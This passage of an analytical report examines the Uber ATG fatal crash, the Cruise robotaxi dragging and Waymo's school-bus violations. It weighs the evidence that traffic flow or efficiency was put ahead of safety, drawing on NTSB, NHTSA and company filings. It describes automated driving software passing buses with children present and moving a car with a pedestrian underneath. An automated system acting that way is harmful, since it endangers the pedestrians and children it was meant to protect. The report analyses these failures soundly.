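ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced the hold because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The hold was a form of false-alarm suppression, applied after the software had already judged a collision to be imminent.

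The concern about needless braking was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG's cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, though such braking later led to the Zoox and Cruise recalls. The NTSB accepted that a momentary hold on braking may be reasonable from a technical perspective in a developmental system. It objected to combining the hold with a design that kept the car from braking hard when it could not avoid a crash.

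The combination meant that the third step would rarely apply. A hazard triggered the hold only if the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and after another second of travel the car would need to brake even harder. At the recorded speeds, stopping short of Herzberg would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s² when the hold began and about 46 m/s², five times what the car could achieve, when it ended. Unless the other party moved away or the alarm proved false, the car wouldn't brake hard after the delay, even for a collision it might have avoided by braking earlier.

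### The impact speed with and without the hold

The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) when the hold began, 40.5 mph when it ended and 39 mph at impact. It had already begun to slow for a planned right turn. These speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact at the start of the hold and 3.5 metres away at the end. If a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from v₀ to v according to

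v² = v₀² − 2ad

With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the first set of figures gives 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h. The table compares this with the results under other assumptions.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 63 km/h (39 mph) |
| One-second hold, then 7 m/s² at once | 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| No hold, 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h (18 mph) |
| No hold, 7 m/s² with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
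| No hold, 7 m/s² with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 35 km/h (22 mph) |
| No hold, 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.6 m short |

These simplified calculations assume that speed changed evenly between the recorded readings and that the brakes responded immediately. In the last row, a braking delay of 0.1 seconds would use up the margin. The rows with a jerk limit start from a deceleration of 1 m/s², roughly the rate at which the car was already slowing for the turn. The calculations also assume that Herzberg stays at the point of impact, although a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear, about 0.4 seconds more in the third row.

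All the rows without a hold assume that the software would brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision within its limits, which ATG's rules forbade. If ATG had removed only the hold, the car would have sounded its alert and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier. If ATG had removed both the hold and the ban on braking to soften a crash but kept the jerk limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 50 km/h. To stop short of her within both limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

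### Why Volvo's own brakes were off

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when ATG's system took control. Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two technical reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

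Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

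Switching these systems off removed a protection that would probably have saved her life or at least made the impact less severe. The documented reason was unrelated to speed or comfort. ATG later fixed the radar interference by changing its radar frequency, and the conflict between braking commands by agreeing with Volvo on which would take priority.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it. Investigators estimated that an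 attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

They linked this distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. Research has found that people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. ATG relied on her as the main safeguard in its emergency procedure, but the software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

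The NTSB named ATG's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, although ATG had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller had warned Uber executives about safety problems in the programme.

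ATG had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, a second person recorded unusual events, leaving the driver free to watch the road. ATG then gave both jobs to one operator, with a tablet to simplify recording. It told investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that Uber could log with a single pair of drivers. The NTSB concluded that the decision gave the remaining operator more to do, removed a safeguard and made the effects of poor oversight worse.

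Two further contributing factors came from outside the company. Herzberg crossed the road at night, outside a crosswalk and in front of an approaching car, and the methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

### Reports of pressure for a smoother ride

Business Insider published an investigation in November 2018 based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, most of them unnamed. The employees said that the unit's leaders feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and that they wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride planned for around April 2018. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a public demonstration planned for the end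 of 2018. Engineers said their software was so immature that they could meet such a target only by having the car ignore some of what it detected.

The commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* compares this to turning down a dial so that the car brakes for fewer things, which has the same effect as raising its braking threshold.

Two days after the product team's document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said a sudden manoeuvre could endanger the car if its operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Business Insider noted that gentler responses might also have made the ride smoother, and reported that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". In a shorter article for the same outlet, *Uber employees say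 the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort stated as fact that a desire to impress Khosrowshahi partly motivated the decision.

The engineers' stated reason agrees with what ATG later told investigators about false alarms, and with the preliminary findings of May 2018. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet quoted investigators as finding that Uber kept automatic braking off while the car was under computer control to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The document and the email were two days apart, which suggests a link, but the engineers may already have been working on the problem. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions ride comfort or the demonstration.

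Employees also told Business Insider that bonuses rewarded some staff for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since ended them. In its safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One such measure was the distance a car drove without human help, which is much like California's miles per disengagement.

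### Grading the efficiency link

ATG itself said that it delayed emergency braking to suppress false alarms. Whether that counts as putting efficiency before safety depends on why it wanted fewer false alarms. The documented reasons concern extreme or erratic manoeuvres, not comfort or travel time. That ATG weakened the brakes for a smoother ride remains an allegation, based on accounts from unnamed employees and on documents that only the press has described, one of which gives a different reason.

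The jerk limit supports a link only by inference. A low limit keeps braking gentle, and on the calculation above, ATG's limit would have added about 22 km/h to the impact speed even if ATG had allowed immediate braking. However, the NTSB does not record why ATG chose 5 m/s³, and braking that builds gradually also gives the driver behind more time to react.

The strongest evidence of an efficiency aim concerns staffing. ATG said that switching to one operator allowed it to run more test cars, and investigators found that the switch increased the risk. The claim that a second operator would have saved Herzberg remains an inference. That operator might have been looking at a laptop, as the job required, but their presence would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

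### What Uber changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). By then it had changed its emergency procedure, its predictions and its staffing:

- The car no longer held back its brakes in an emergency, and it braked hard even if it could only soften the impact. ATG raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
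- The software kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while ATG's system was driving.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

ATG reported that false alarms had not increased. This suggests the hold was unnecessary at 25 mph with the improved software, but not that ATG could have safely removed it from the earlier version at 45 mph.

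ATG also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. ATG reported that the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. In the replay, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

The replay changed many parts of the software, so it doesn't isolate the effect of action suppression. It does show how important it was to recognise her early. Stopping within 88 metres from about 45 mph takes an average deceleration of only 2.3 m/s², a third of the old limit. If the original software had recognised her at that distance, the car could have stopped without triggering the emergency procedure.

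The NTSB recommended that ATG finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Dedicated standards for such systems now exist. The board asked NHTSA to require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles on public roads. It also asked Arizona to grant permits only after experts had reviewed a company's plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona under the same conditions as ATG had.

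## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian and stopped, then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The software was trying to pull over out of traffic, which raises the question of whether Cruise had put traffic flow ahead of a person's safety. Investigators hired by Cruise instead blamed the software's misclassification of the collision.

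The investigators came from the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) released a redacted copy of their root-cause analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines in the two documents and criticised the car's design in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### Two collisions in three seconds

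At about 9:29 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light with a Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane, and then fled.

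The times in this table are Exponent's, as are most of the speeds. Koopman read the first two speeds from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
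| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented the robotaxi from hitting the pedestrian only if the software had triggered it at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

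The software had earlier signs of danger, however. It was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi was still about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her, more than three times its stopping distance. Software that took two seconds to react to the first collision could still have avoided the second. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the second impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first.

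Koopman also objects that the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph as it approached the crosswalk, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian. A preference for keeping the car moving could explain the acceleration, but so could overconfidence in the prediction, and the published analysis doesn't separate the two.

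### How the software chose to pull over

When something goes wrong, an automated driving system with nobody at the wheel needs a way to end the trip in a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body whose terminology the industry uses, defines this as a stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. As Koopman points out, this need not be the option with the least risk, despite the name.

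Cruise's cars could reach this condition in several ways, depending on how much of the system still worked. After some malfunctions, the car could pull over. If it had partly lost its main driving functions, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If it had lost them entirely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

Leaving the lane is usually better than stopping in it, because a stationary car may hold up traffic or be hit by another driver. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* warns that a robotaxi "frozen with indecision" can impede firefighters and paramedics. But NHTSA (2023) noted in its summary of the later recall that further movement after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash.

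Cruise's software determined how the car responded to a collision based on what it had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would pull over in many cases and remain stationary in others, but redactions hide the full set of rules. Exponent found that a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. On 2 October, the software recorded a side collision, which it treated as less severe, so it ordered an "outermost lane stop", a move to the edge of the road.

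| Judgement | Software's conclusion | Actual situation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car hit | A vulnerable road user or small object | A pedestrian | None |
| Where the impact occurred | Side | Front | It chose to pull over |
| Whether the car was already in an acceptable place to stop | No | Yes, it was in the outermost lane | It moved off to find one |

The software could no longer identify the pedestrian before the impact, but this did not affect its decision, because it treated every object other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user. Its error was about her position. The lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the tracking data placed her at the side of the car. Exponent named this error as the root cause of the car's movement.

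The third error came from the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the lane. The robotaxi had already stopped in the lane the manoeuvre was meant to reach. With a correct map, it would apparently have stayed there despite mistaking the direction of the impact.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact and brought the car to rest three seconds later. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel's report, writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The car stopped because of the apparent malfunction, not because it recognised a person. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

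### Complaints about blocked streets

Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) covered traffic disruption by the two companies' cars in San Francisco in January 2023, and officials' criticism that the companies wanted to keep basic operating data confidential. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run its driverless taxis around the clock. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reported that the approval came despite complaints about traffic hold-ups and delays to first responders. Two days later the Los Angeles Times reported that a long line of stationary Cruise robotaxis had clogged streets in the North Beach district.

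San Francisco had safety concerns as well as traffic concerns. City Attorney David Chiu recalled in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before it approved their expansion. After two incidents in August, one a collision with a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

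These complaints gave Cruise a reason to move stopped cars out of the way, and Koopman suggests they may have influenced the design. He writes only that "one can imagine" such a series of decisions, and cites no internal document recording one. Neither Cruise's recall report nor Exponent's published analysis links the complaints to the pullover rule.

The complaints of 2023 can't explain why Cruise first adopted the behaviour, because the company recalled driverless software produced from 26 October 2021 onwards and estimated that every copy had the defect. The complaints may still have discouraged Cruise from making its cars stay put more often.

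### Misclassification or a preference for traffic flow

Cruise's documents show that traffic flow was one of its aims. The company wrote in the recall report that its cars were designed to "minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible" after a collision. That sentence does not show how Cruise weighed safety against disruption, and some disruption, such as a blocked ambulance, is also a danger. Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over, but the public version of the analysis omits that justification.

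The car moved because its software misclassified where the impact occurred. Under Cruise's existing rules, it should have stayed in its lane after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, even if it blocked traffic. Had the software located the impact correctly, the car would have stayed there instead of trying to clear the road. Neither this error nor the one in the map shows any sign of a preference for speed.

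The published analysis does not explain why the software let the car drive off after a side impact, and it describes no check for a person under the car. The software had registered a presumed collision with a vulnerable road user and had lost track of that person, yet the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

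A person could have checked the scene with little delay before the robotaxi pulled over. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these contractors to confirm the account. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

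The threshold rule for protective actions shows how little such a wait would have cost. If staying put for a minute delays 20 people whose time is worth $20 an hour each, the delay costs about $7. If dragging a person does harm worth $1 million, waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds about 1 in 150,000. The chance is far higher than that when a car has just hit a presumed pedestrian and lost track of them. The delay would cost more if the car were holding up an ambulance, but an assistant who saw the ambulance could then move the car.

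Given such lopsided numbers, Cruise's engineers seem more likely to have overlooked the possibility of a person under the car than to have considered it and chosen traffic flow. The omission still favoured movement, because the car pulled over by default when its information was wrong. The aim of limiting disruption is documented, but its role in causing the dragging is an inference, and the idea that Cruise adopted the rule in response to the city's complaints is conjecture.

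Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact, and that business and publicity interests seem to have motivated Cruise to remove safety drivers. GM's annual report for 2022, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, gave Cruise's goal as delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric". This shows that Cruise wanted to deploy quickly, but not that it decided to remove drivers before the cars were ready, so the link between efficiency goals and the absence of a driver is also an inference.

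An independent investigation of the design might have produced different evidence. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and its scope did not include reviewing the company's safety systems and culture. Quinn Emanuel also left safety processes out of its review. Its clients included Cruise and GM, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observed that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions.

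### Suspension, recall and closure

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons: the pullover had increased the risk of further injury, which indicated that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash.

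Cruise maintained that it had played the full video at that meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played it or tried to, that internet problems had probably interfered, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and federal authorities later penalised the company over its reporting.

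Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles the following month. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Testing with a small fleet could easily miss a fault this rare that would eventually show up in a large commercial fleet.

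Cruise updated its software and stated that a car with the new version would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not specify whether the update located impacts more accurately, made the car stay put after more kinds of collision, or did both. It is therefore unclear whether Cruise changed the rule for when a car pulls over after a collision or only the information that the rule used.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, attributes GM's eventual decision to close Cruise to the crash and the incomplete report that followed.

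NHTSA had meanwhile been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injury. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. The agency did not state whether the cars had been cautious enough. It closed the inquiry in January 2025 because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads.

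## Waymo's robotaxis at school buses and near a school, 2025–2026

During the 2025–26 school year, driverless cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In January 2026, another Waymo car hit a child near a school. Waymo attributed some of the bus violations to a feature meant to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way. This explanation links the violations to a concern for traffic flow more directly than any published document does in the Cruise case. No such evidence exists for the collision with the child.

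### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the driver's side) is out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across its front and drove down the road past its other side. It passed close to children getting off the bus. A local television station aired a video of the manoeuvre.

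Waymo responded that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. If so, the violation resulted from a failure of perception rather than from the car's priorities. However, the children and the bus's crossing arm, a safety bar that swings out from the front of the bus, were on the side from which the car approached.

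NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Most of the evidence comes from Austin because its school district has cameras on all 519 buses. The district listed 19 violations in a letter to Waymo on 20 November and had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In one case, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety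 Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

### The feature that moved the cars on

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. It explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer completes. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. At a stopped school bus, this could go wrong as follows:

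1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as the law requires.
2. The software wrongly concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. It moved the car on to clear the way.
4. The car passed the bus while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Although the feature was older, Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August, deployed widely in mid-September, that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated the robotaxi as blocking another vehicle when the robotaxi should have stayed where it was.

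The violations therefore needed both a bad prediction and a rule that acted on it. Waymo's description of the remedy shows that, in the old software, keeping out of other vehicles' way could override a stop that protects children. The new software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The old rule was thus efficiency-weighted, and its link to these violations is documented in Waymo's own words. However, the rule was meant to keep other vehicles moving, often the school bus itself, and nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo was trying to shorten its passengers' trips.

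The recall report explains only some of the violations. Waymo connected 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the faulty release. The remaining cases may have had other causes, such as failing to recognise the bus's signals.

Waymo said that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. It accepted that driving past may be riskier than staying stopped.

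### Violations after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district complained that five violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to it about the update. Those violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

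In the same letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had paused, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall but refused to pause.

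The later violations are harder to explain away. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

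The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Cruise's design, counts two failed fixes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. Either would have cost money or reduced coverage, so Waymo's refusal to pause suggests that it valued continued service above removing the remaining risk. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, however, Waymo said it refused because it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers.

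In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, as the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

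Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the recall left some cause of illegal passing in place. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the later incidents could have accumulated over a longer period. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because that period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to have recorded the car.

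### The remote assistant's answer on 12 January

One of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it.

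The car then contacted remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give driverless cars information or advice. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody was hurt.

The assistant's wrong answer therefore led directly to the violation, and the software contributed by treating one answer as enough to proceed. Koopman had argued that Cruise's car could have avoided dragging a pedestrian by waiting for a remote human to confirm that the way was clear. Waymo's car did wait for a human, but the human was wrong. A stricter design might require a second opinion before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus, or keep the car stopped until the bus leaves.

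The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", what images the agent saw or how long they had to look at them. If Waymo pressed its agents to answer quickly, that would be an organisational efficiency target, but the preliminary report mentions no such pressure. It also doesn't mention the feature for priority vehicles. Any role for an efficiency aim in this violation remains conjecture, and the car had no passenger whose time it could have saved.

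### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its investigation in Austin, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car had dropped off a passenger outside the school at about 8:30 am and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road between it and a large SUV stopped ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h).

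Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

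The comparison appears to hold the approach speed fixed, so it measures how fast a driver reacts but not how carefully the driver approached. Koopman raised this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), arguing that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video.

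The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before. At 17 mph, the car was well within the limit at the scene but slightly above the school-zone limit. A small difference in speed would have made a large difference to the outcome. Under the constant-braking formula used for the Uber crash, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6², or 253. This table applies the same reduction to other starting speeds.

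| Speed before braking | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (limit at the scene) | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph (as recorded) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 15 mph (limit in the adjacent zone) | Stops just short |

The calculation is rough because Waymo rounded its figures, and a car going at another speed would have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. It also leaves out the distance covered before the brakes engaged. Including it would make the results worse in the faster rows and better in the slower ones. Still, the calculation suggests that both sides have a point. The car braked far better than Waymo's model driver, and a car going 2 mph slower with the same brakes might not have hit her. Driving a 200-metre block at 15 mph instead of 17 mph takes about three and a half seconds longer.

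NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to speed limits, and how the car responded after the impact. Preliminary facts suggest that the response was better than in the Cruise case. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

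### "Confidently assertive" driving

Seven weeks before the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's senior director of product management Chris Ludwick said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", in an interview for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He called the change necessary for expanding the service in San Francisco, where the streets are busy, and argued that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

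Residents had noticed a difference in how the cars drove. One saw two Waymo cars changing lanes together in a tunnel in September 2025. A pedestrian in a crosswalk said a car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn that September. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking.

Ludwick gave the example that Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver usually would. Traffic law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. He attributed such changes to regular software updates but did not specify which thresholds, planning penalties or training data Waymo had altered, so outsiders can't tell whether "assertive" describes one setting or the combined effect of many improvements.

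The wider push for assertive driving has a similar aim to the feature behind the recall, since both try to stop a waiting car from holding up traffic. The faulty release also reached most of the fleet in the same month that residents were noticing bolder driving. But the feature for priority vehicles already existed, and Waymo attributes the fault to a change in prediction. According to the recall, traffic flow played a role in some of the bus violations, while any role for the wider push is inferred from the similar aims and dates.

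The case is weaker still for the Santa Monica collision. A car programmed to drive more cautiously might have passed the queue at walking pace, but this one was driving 8 mph below the speed limit, and no published document connects its speed to the push for assertiveness. Only Waymo's logs and design documents could show whether an earlier version of the software would have driven more slowly. The NTSB expected its Austin investigation to take 12 to 14 months and had not announced a probable cause for either event by late November 2026.

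### Waymo's crash record

Waymo answered the criticism mainly by citing its overall safety record. It told CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also reports the company's claim of 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury. By December 2025, Waymo counted 100 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta.

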